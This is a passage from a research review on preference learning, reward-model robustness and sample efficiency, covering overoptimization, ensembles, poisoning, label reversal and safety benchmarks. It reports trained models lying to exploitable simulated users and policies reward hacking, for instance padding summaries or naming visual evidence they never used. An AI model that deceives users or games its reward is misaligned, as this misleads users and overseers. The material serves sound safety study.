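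These lies are a problem for the argument that robustness makes AI safer. The training used the simulated users' ratings directly, so the lies did not come from errors in a reward model that a better method could fix.

Methods that tolerate wrong labels would not necessarily help either. They discount ratings that are exceptions to the general pattern, but if a model can recognise exploitable users, the harmful ratings are the general pattern within that group.

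Williams and colleagues also tried to train the model over conversations of up to ten steps, where it would have had more time to influence people. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they had seen with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimizer and expect better ones to succeed. If they are right, an unreliable algorithm can protect users. But slow manipulation may instead be hard to learn, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

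Comparing El and Zou's two training methods partly tests whether more robust methods make models safer, since text feedback extracts more information from each reader than plain selection does. Text feedback won slightly more often on average. Its rate of problems was higher in six of the table's ten comparisons, lower in three and the same in one. Learning more from each judgement did not make the models reliably safer, but the differences are too small to show that it made them less safe.

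Zhang and colleagues give clearer evidence that the effect of more training depends on the feedback. When half of the simulated users wanted validation, the model had become more lenient by step 30 of 100. When a quarter did, the change took until step 60 or 100. When none did, the model never became more lenient, however far it moved from its starting point.

A stronger optimizer should therefore help when the best answer also gets the best rating, as it did after Chandna and colleagues restored the missing passages, but it should produce more lies when a lie gets the best rating.

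Williams and colleagues expect this especially from algorithms that explore more widely. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations. The reply then has a 27% chance of appearing in 3,200 conversations, and KTO cannot reinforce a reply that never appears. An algorithm designed to try unusual replies would probably produce it sooner. Asghari and colleagues used better exploration to reduce the number of human judgements that training needs, so improving sample efficiency could also make it easier for a model to learn which users it can exploit.

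## Tests of robust and sample-efficient methods

The safety claim assumes that robust methods reduce errors in learned rewards and that sample-efficient methods do so with fewer labels. Researchers have tested both assumptions, usually with a large AI model in place of human raters. Most of the methods reduce the fault they target, but few eliminate it.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2020. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people's opinion of them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

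A reward model's bias towards long summaries is an example of an error a policy can exploit. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

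Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because every new policy needs new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a cheaper way. They had a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy optimises the proxy's score. Researchers can then score any output with both models and see where the two diverge. Gao and colleagues summarised their results in two formulas:

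$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting model. The left formula applies when a system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the other applies to reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

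Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Choosing the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so 148 answers give a divergence of 4 and a $d$ of 2. The gain is then $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$, the highest possible with these constants. With about 22,000 answers, which take about 150 times as much computation to generate, $d$ is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. With 24 million, it falls to zero.

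Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

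Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

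The drift a reward model can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. In best-of-$n$ selection, the drift $K$ is roughly $\ln n$, so ten times as many comparisons justify searching through about ten times as many candidates. Before this result, a developer could measure where a particular reward model started to fail, but had no rule for predicting how that point would move with more labels.

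To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched through up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain. A formula in which gains grew in proportion to the data explained only 57%.

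However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new policy. Their formula predicts the highest gain a developer can reach, but not how quality falls after that. A gold model is also learned, so an answer it scores highly might still mislead a person.

### Averaging several reward models

An obvious defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. If each makes different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them will get a low score from the others. How well this works depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ models has error variance

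$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Averaging models cancels only the part of the error that differs between them. If their errors are independent, averaging four models leaves 25% of the original error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models leave 62.5%, ten leave 55%, and no number leaves less than 50%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this to a policy that searches for high scores. When a system picks the best-scoring of $k$ answers, the score overstates the answer's quality, on average, by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln k}$, where $v$ is the error variance that remains after averaging, excluding any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. An ensemble lowers $v$, which lets a developer optimise harder, but only up to a point. If a developer accepts the limit for one reward model with 32 candidates, four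 models with a correlation of 0.5 would keep the same limit with 256 candidates, and an unlimited number of such models would keep it with 1,024.

Many developers use disagreement between the models in an ensemble as a warning sign. This works for errors that only some of the models make. If every model scores confidently worded answers two points too high, their scores will agree and the ensemble will look reliable. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error, because the scores would be the same if those answers really were two points better. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

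In one of their tests, averaging four learned judges reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they measured these errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all four.

They also ran a test on school mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and different combinations of five judges chose among them. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107 on the study's scale. But the five judges together chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer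 among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably choose better answers than a plain average.

The shared errors may also become harder to remove during training. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers repeatedly update a policy and its evaluator together, the two often end up with the same blind spots. This is part of their hypothesis about reward hacking in general, and the strength of the effect probably varies between training methods.

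### Discounting unreliable scores

Another approach keeps a single reward model and gives less weight to scores that could easily be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. An error does the most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average, because training then changes that answer's likelihood in the wrong direction.

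For each answer $j$, they calculate how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change before the answer crossed the average:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

$A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group's average. The vector $h_j$ lists the features the reward model extracts from the answer, and $\bar h$ is the average of these features over the group. $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the training is. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and every answer's features are a distance of 1 from the average. An answer that scores 1 point above average keeps 90% of its influence on training, and one that scores 0.2 above keeps half. An answer only 0.05 above average gets a weight of −1, so training treats it as slightly below average.

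Ono and colleagues tested this method with a gold model. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer, for four of the six combinations of model and task.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
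| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Behaviour-supported optimization | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Discounting scores that could flip | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The new method came first in five of the six combinations, though in one its lead was only about one point. On the instruction-following tasks, standard reinforcement learning made the models worse, while the new method improved them. But it brought no improvement for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, where an earlier method did best. The ensemble did particularly badly with the smallest model, and giving it larger reward models did not help.

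The new method also can't replace the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Ono and colleagues reduced that penalty to a tenth of its usual value, quality collapsed with both their method and the standard one. For every method, they also chose the settings that scored best on the gold model. A real developer has no gold model, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

The advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on the least data (116,000 comparisons), and it was larger for small models than for big ones. A poorly funded developer therefore has more to gain from the method than a leading laboratory, whatever the developer wants to train.

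### Answers designed to fool reward models

The tests so far measure how well reward models work when a policy searches for high scores. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead tested reward models on pairs of prepared answers, one sound and one flawed. For most pairs, lawyers wrote or revised a sound answer to a question about law, policy or compliance. A language model then rewrote it to introduce a single fault, such as a made-up authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping the length and structure the same. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark and covered general topics.

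Eight published reward models scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on particular faults were much worse. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, one reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher only 21.4% of the time. A policy trained against that model would probably learn to express more certainty than it should.

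Larger reward models did not always score higher. A model with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9%, while one from another developer with only 3 billion scored 82.8%. The larger model did beat a 1.8-billion-parameter version from its own family, which scored 70.0%, so size seems to help, but other differences in training can matter more.

To repair these faults, Liu and colleagues edit the reward model directly. Its final layer turns an answer's features into a score by multiplying them by a list of weights, $w$. They take the pairs that fooled the reward model and measure how the features of the flawed answers differ from those of the sound ones. They then remove the part of $w$ that responds to these differences:

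$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

$P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the differences, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs only a small set of examples and no retraining. It raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points on the faults it targeted, compared with about 7 points for the better of two retraining methods. On other faults, three of the eight reward models became worse by up to 1.9 points.

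This kind of repair works only for faults that someone has already identified, and a policy in training can find new ones. Someone could also use the same edit in reverse, labelling the overconfident answers as sound to make a reward model less sensitive to honest caveats.

### Wrong labels

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the benchmark tests that Abdelkareem and colleagues later reviewed. Simulated robots had to walk, press a button or sweep an object into place. The simulated raters compared pairs of clips and were imperfect in different ways. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chose at random with odds that depended on how different the two clips were, and another paid more attention to the end of a clip. Others skipped pairs in which neither clip showed the desired behaviour, or marked close pairs as equal.

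Wrong labels often hurt both methods Lee and colleagues tested. On a difficult four-legged walking task, raters who skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than a perfect rater who always picked a winner. Apparently, even a correct label can do harm if it overstates a tiny difference.

Even an ideal learning method needs more comparisons when some labels are wrong. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. If the rater picks the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, the maximum falls to 0.53 bits, so the developer needs at least 1.9 times as many comparisons to learn the same amount.

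One way to make training more tolerant is label smoothing, which Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, use in a method called SEER. The pairwise loss normally keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, so a reward model can become extremely confident on the strength of one label. Smoothing replaces a label of "100% A" with one of "$1-\lambda$ A and $\lambda$ B". The loss is then smallest when the gap between the scores is

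$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 2.94 if $\lambda$ is 0.05. A single mistaken label can no longer pull the scores arbitrarily far apart. SEER also makes cautious estimates of the value of actions that the robot has rarely tried.

Bai and colleagues tested SEER on recorded robot behaviour with comparisons by real people, who presumably made ordinary mistakes. On four maze tasks, it reached an average score of 58.7, compared with 20.2 for a standard reward model and 49.4 for a more elaborate one. A method with access to the true reward scored 58.8. On four robotic manipulation tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 72.8 to 77.0, and a competing method reached 79.3. These results combine the effects of smoothing and the cautious estimates. Bai and colleagues also found that too much smoothing worsened performance.

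Language models are similarly tolerant of random disagreement. When Aouad and colleagues added randomness to their gold model's choices, with more errors on close pairs, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels changed. The highest gain still grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, although the fit was slightly looser.

Random errors are relatively harmless because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 10% of all labels are flipped at random, A still wins 66% of the comparisons. Errors that favour one side can reverse the preference. If slick presentation misleads 30% of the people who would otherwise have chosen A into choosing B, A's share falls to 49%, and even a method that tolerates random errors will learn to prefer B.

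### Poisoned and skewed feedback

An attacker can also supply misleading labels on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested how vulnerable language models are to poisoning during preference learning. It found that larger models were not inherently more resistant, so scaling up models may not solve the problem.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that robust methods could not fully fix the problem it studied without lowering the model's output quality. Developers facing this trade-off may accept some of the problem to keep a more useful product.

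Feedback can be skewed without an attacker. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, from an image and a question, whether to answer or refuse. They used automatic scoring rules instead of human ratings, which let them control exactly how the reward was wrong. One rule scored only the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model then judged the results.

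With this skewed rule, the share of outputs that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. But the judge rated 54.9% of the larger model's outputs worse than those the model had produced before reinforcement learning. A better rule, which also compared outputs with reference answers, lowered the larger model's figures to 11.9% and 26.4%. Improving the feedback therefore reduced a decline in quality that increasing the model's size had not prevented.

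Adding more checks did not always reduce exploitation. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded the 2-billion-parameter model for mentioning visual evidence, which they detected with keywords, exploitation rose from 25.5% to 27.7% overall and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous questions. The model could earn the extra reward by naming objects it had not used to reach its answer. On a separate task with charts, exploitation fell when a language model checked whether the evidence matched the image.

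Another test compared training algorithms under an extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal phrase. RLOO, which reached a high reward fastest, produced exploitative outputs 67% to 68% of the time. GRPO, which was slower, did so 48% to 53% of the time. This supports the earlier suspicion that a stronger optimizer does more damage when the feedback rewards the wrong thing, although few developers would use a reward this bad.

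### How many labels developers need

Published label counts vary enormously, mostly because the tasks do.

| Work | Task | Human or simulated comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated backflip | 900 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Video games | about 5,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated running robot | 100 |
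| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | Chatbot answers | fewer than 20,000, matching a standard method with 200,000 |

With 100 labels, SEER achieved 96% of the best performance on the running task. On a simulated construction task, it outperformed an earlier method while using 30% of the samples. A program supplied the labels in these experiments and never made a mistake, so people would probably have to provide more labels. A robot with a few joints is also much easier to learn about than written language.

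One way to save labels is to ask better questions. Zhou and Biyik keep track of many reward models that are all consistent with the answers so far, and choose the comparison from which they expect to learn the most:

$$\text{expected information} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each model's prediction})$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one candidate reward model gives answer A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models predict 50%, the question provides no information, because either result would fit both models equally well.

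This calculation takes a lot of computing time for neural networks because it normally requires training many of them. Zhou and Biyik reduce that time by varying each network along a few directions instead of changing all its parameters. In simulated control tasks, their method needed as few labels as four common alternatives, or fewer, and ran much faster.

However, choosing questions by disagreement has the same weakness as ensembles when all the candidate models make the same mistake. The models then predict the same result, so the method doesn't select questions that would expose the mistake. A random sample would at least include some of those questions. This may be one reason why Gleave and Irving found, as Afrin and Shihab note, that choosing questions with an ensemble worked no better than choosing them at random. Asghari and colleagues had more success, but they also updated their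 models continually, so better questions may account for only part of the saving.

Collecting more labels brings diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points. By these figures, a developer would need roughly three times as much data to match the gain from doubling the model's size.

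The formula from Aouad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The table shows how much the highest possible gain would fall with fewer than 300,000 comparisons, if the developer allows enough drift to use all the data.

| Comparisons | Every answer relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$) | One answer in 100 relevant ($p = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 91% | 86% |
| 600 | 73% | 54% |

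A group that could afford only a tenth of the labels would therefore lose little of the possible gain. A responsible developer could then check each label more carefully, but more people could also afford to train harmful systems. In the earlier net-harm example, when more people could do so, much less harm per misuse was enough to outweigh the benefits.

### Reversing the labels

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that sample efficiency serves either aim. Hong, Tang and Wang trained reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to infer what a user wants from a few labelled comparisons in the prompt. Changing these examples changes the standard by which the model scores answers, without retraining.

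The model gives each answer a score and also estimates how much evidence it has. To prevent overconfidence, the training penalises it for moving far from an even split between the two answers, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples, $N$, grows. At one of the penalty strengths tested, the loss is smallest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of

$$\frac{N+1}{N+2}.$$

The figure is 67% with one example and 94% with 16, the largest number used in training. Accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as Hong and colleagues supplied more examples.

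Reversing the labels on the examples made the reward model prefer harmful answers. Its parameters stayed the same, so the reversal did not have to overcome any fixed preference for harmless answers that training might have given it. The worked example of the lonely chatbot user showed this symmetry in the equations of preference learning, and this result shows it in a trained model.

Hong and colleagues also tested partial reversals, using pairs of answers to moral dilemmas. If a user reverses 30% of the examples, a perfectly steerable model should agree with the original labels about 70% of the time. Their model came closer to this standard than a chatbot acting as a judge did. A user with mixed or unusual values would benefit, because the reward model would reflect those values more faithfully.

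The steerable model only scores answers, so a user would still need a second model to write them, and would have to use the scores to select among that model's outputs or to train it. The result therefore does not show that someone could turn any chatbot harmful with a few examples. Harmful scoring was already possible, since anyone could train an ordinary reward model on reversed labels, but the method removes most of the work. A person can now change the scoring standard by editing a prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model would need a new dataset and another round of training.

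## Studies of the research field: impact statements and safety benchmarks

Stiennon and colleagues published their warning about manipulation at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so the statements give a rare view of what researchers thought their methods were for. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects 1,898 of them in one dataset. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) sorts a random sample by the kinds of consequence they mention, which include privacy, labour and the environment, but also efficiency and robustness. Some authors apparently counted a technical improvement as a social benefit in itself.

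### What researchers on attacks and defences assume

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why researchers who study attacks on machine learning systems so rarely build attacks that help people resist harmful systems. For *Adversarial for Good?*, they read these researchers' impact statements. Two of the four authors had also worked on the earlier argument about protesters and facial recognition.

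They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack", and dropped titles containing "generative adversarial", which refers to a different technique. This left 154 papers. They checked each one by hand and kept 91, including 16 "spotlight" papers with high review scores.

The four researchers first read most of the spotlight papers and noted recurring assumptions. They turned two of these into codes, or labels, for the full set. All four then coded every spotlight paper, and two of them coded each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion. They also tried to code whether authors saw technology as neutral, but stopped because they could not judge it reliably.

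Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The other three had only a comment that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences.

| What the coders looked for in the 88 statements | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |
| Mentions any negative effect | 45 | 43 | – |
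| Names a security risk | 23 | 65 | – |
| Names a harm to society other than security | 13 | 75 | – |
| Gives a specific example of use | 36 | 52 | – |
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | – |

Of the statements the coders could classify, 85% treated robustness as good in itself. The 11 exceptions often said that its value depends on what the system is for. Huanrui Yang and colleagues, for example, wrote that nobody can ensure that a technique for improving robustness is used only in applications with good effects.

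The phrase "good in itself" probably overstates what the 62 statements show. Albert and colleagues call the assumption "robustness as a final value", and in ethics a final value is something worth having for its own sake. But many of these statements describe robustness as a precondition for using AI in safety-critical settings, and their specific examples are mostly self-driving cars and healthcare. Someone who writes this wants robustness because it prevents crashes. The 62 statements are better understood as recommendations of robustness made without asking whether the system deserved protection.

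The selection of papers may also have biased the result. Searching titles for "robust" favors researchers who are proud of making things robust. The researchers excluded membership inference, although the 2020 argument had cited it as an attack with good uses. The final list also includes some abstract statistics, such as a paper on estimating averages from heavy-tailed data, where it is hard to say whom robustness would protect. The coders had their own view to defend, though at least two people read each statement, which provides some protection against bias.

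Even a perfect count would mainly show what authors were willing to write. The conference required the statements, and authors who wanted to make a good impression had a reason to emphasize benefits. Someone who left out a harmful use may still have thought of it. Albert and colleagues accept this, and their conclusion holds only if the statements accurately reflect the authors' values.

The statements contain no evidence about effects, such as who later used a defence or whether it protected patients more often than it protected police databases. The coders also found that the military had helped to fund 32 of the 91 papers and industry 28. This indicates who was interested in the work, but Albert and colleagues say it would be too simple to conclude that military money leads directly to offensive technology.

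The study is evidence that researchers working on deliberate attacks seldom examined whether most of the gain goes to benign uses, as the safety claim assumes. That assumption could still be true.

### What preference-learning researchers have said about misuse

Some preference-learning researchers have discussed misuse more directly. Lee and colleagues, whose benchmark tests how well methods cope with imperfect raters, warned that malicious users might use the same framework to teach bad behaviour. They asked researchers to think carefully about safety but proposed no safeguard.

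Bai and colleagues wrote that a malicious user could manipulate preferences to instil harmful behaviour, and that their method, by reducing the number of labels needed, simplifies teaching "both desirable and undesirable behaviors". In one demonstration, they used only 200 preference labels to teach a simulated cheetah an unusual behaviour, running on its hind legs.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied systems that infer what people want by watching them instead of asking them to compare outputs. Such systems usually assume the person already knows what their actions do. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random. If she knows the buttons make no difference, her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. But if she is still learning, she will tend to repeat a choice that produced the fruit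 she likes and abandon one that didn't, so the changes in her behaviour show which fruit she prefers.

A system that infers a person's reward function can fail badly if it ignores that the person is still learning. In one simulation with 25 possible reward functions, a system that treated a learner as an expert gave the correct function a probability barely above 4%, the chance of guessing it at random. Allowing for learning usually fixed the problem, even when the system had some details of the learning process wrong. This makes the system more robust to mistaken assumptions about people.

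Giles and Chan then pointed out that better inference can serve harmful goals as well as good ones. It is as hard to write down a reward for a "purposely rude car" as for a courteous one, and better inference makes both easier. They added that a better model of someone's browsing preferences could help criminals write more effective personalised scams. This adds to the warning by Stiennon and colleagues, because a scammer could learn from ordinary behaviour without hiring raters.

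Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) worried about errors instead. Their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, presents tools for inspecting a reward function before anyone trains a policy on it. In one simple game, an agent should earn a point for reaching a goal square, but the reward function had learned to give a point when no goal was visible. This rule normally works because the agent covers the goal on arrival. When the researchers removed the goal entirely, the function still gave nearly a full point. They did not discuss misuse, and the downside they mentioned was that tools like theirs could create "a false sense of security" because they can miss problems.

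Some of this research may add nothing to the danger. The theorists who devised the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories argued in their impact statement that their work does not meaningfully increase anyone's power to influence people, because targeted influence is easy enough without it. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments already influence people, and companies already optimise for engagement and purchases.

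This argument is convincing for a theory about which objectives are desirable. It is less convincing for methods that save labels or tolerate errors, because they make what the theorists call easy even easier. How much this matters depends on which models a malicious developer can already use, since the reward model in the British persuasion experiments improved open models far more than commercial ones.

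These statements are individual cases, so they can't show how common such warnings are, and they contain arguments but no tests. Hong and colleagues came closer to a test when they reversed the labels on their steerable reward model, though they did not use the model to train a harmful chatbot.

### Measuring whether a safety benchmark is about safety

Researchers who say their method improves safety usually support the claim with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether such benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is their word for presenting a more capable model as a safer one. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had called for differential progress.

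The method starts with a table of benchmark scores. For language models, the team used 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

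Next, they combined the 12 scores into one with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most:

$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

$B$ is the rescaled table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights. If there were only two benchmarks and they tended to rise together, both weights would be 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above on one and one below on the other would score 0. For the chat models, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

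The last step compares this capability score with each safety benchmark, after flipping any scale on which higher meant less safe. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. When there are no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose that five models have the same order on both, except that first and second place are swapped, and so are fourth and fifth. The squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho$ is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. Opposite orders would give −100%.

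For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and they call any correlation below 40% low.

### Results for human preferences

The study included two tests of how much people like a model's answers. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations in a way meant to match human preferences. Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation with capability, and MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation. The correlations with the computing power used in training were nearly the same, at 61.5% and 79.8%.

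These tests therefore ranked chat models much as another capability benchmark would. A company could climb either ranking by training a larger model, without making it less likely to deceive or manipulate people. This matters for the methods in the previous section because researchers often judged them by how frequently another model preferred their outputs. A higher win rate shows that the judge model prefers a method's outputs more often, but showing that those outputs are safer takes other evidence.

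A correlation across different models can't show what a particular method does to one model. If researchers train the same starting model twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a more robust one, the starting model's size can't explain any difference in the results. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant can help, but they doubt that this is enough in practice, because others tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

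More capable chat models were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and the safety score. The correlation was almost the same for base models (−65.6%), so preference training alone is unlikely to explain it. More capable models also showed much more knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Such knowledge lowers the safety score on these tests, and the correlations ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%.

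### Results for different kinds of robustness

"Robustness" covered tests with almost opposite results.

| Test | What the model has to withstand | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other changes to ordinary questions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level attacks | 45.8% |
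| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round restrictions | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of text that an algorithm optimises to break restrictions | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD | Tiny changes to an image, computed to cause an error | −41.8% |

Tests with fixed, difficult inputs mostly measured a model's general capability. Scores on AdvGLUE's original questions, without any attack, already had a 61.7% correlation with general capability, so the typos and paraphrases hardly made the benchmark more distinctive. But more capable models did, if anything, slightly worse on tests with jailbreaks and computed attacks.

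That last pattern is uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human jailbreak result would run from roughly −63% to +8%, but models from the same family are not fully independent. It is safer to conclude that greater ability did not increase resistance to jailbreaks than to conclude that it reduced resistance.

None of these tests measures how well a reward model performs when labels are wrong or when a policy exploits its errors. Most robust preference-learning methods try to fix these two problems, so the study doesn't directly show whether fixing them counts as differential progress. It does show that one kind of robustness improved almost automatically as models became more capable, while another did not.

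### Why a low correlation is not enough

A low correlation shows that a benchmark isn't just another test of ability, but leaves open what it does measure. Scores assigned at random would have a correlation near zero, and so might scores based on the length of a model's answers. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality.

Noise can also hide a real link to capability, so a carelessly made benchmark could pass the test just because its scores are noisy. If the true correlation is 80%, but only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects lasting differences between models, the expected measured correlation falls to about $80\% \times \sqrt{0.25} = 40\%$.

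Sometimes the choice of formula decides the matter. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is important for reward models that are supposed to know when they are unsure. One common measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

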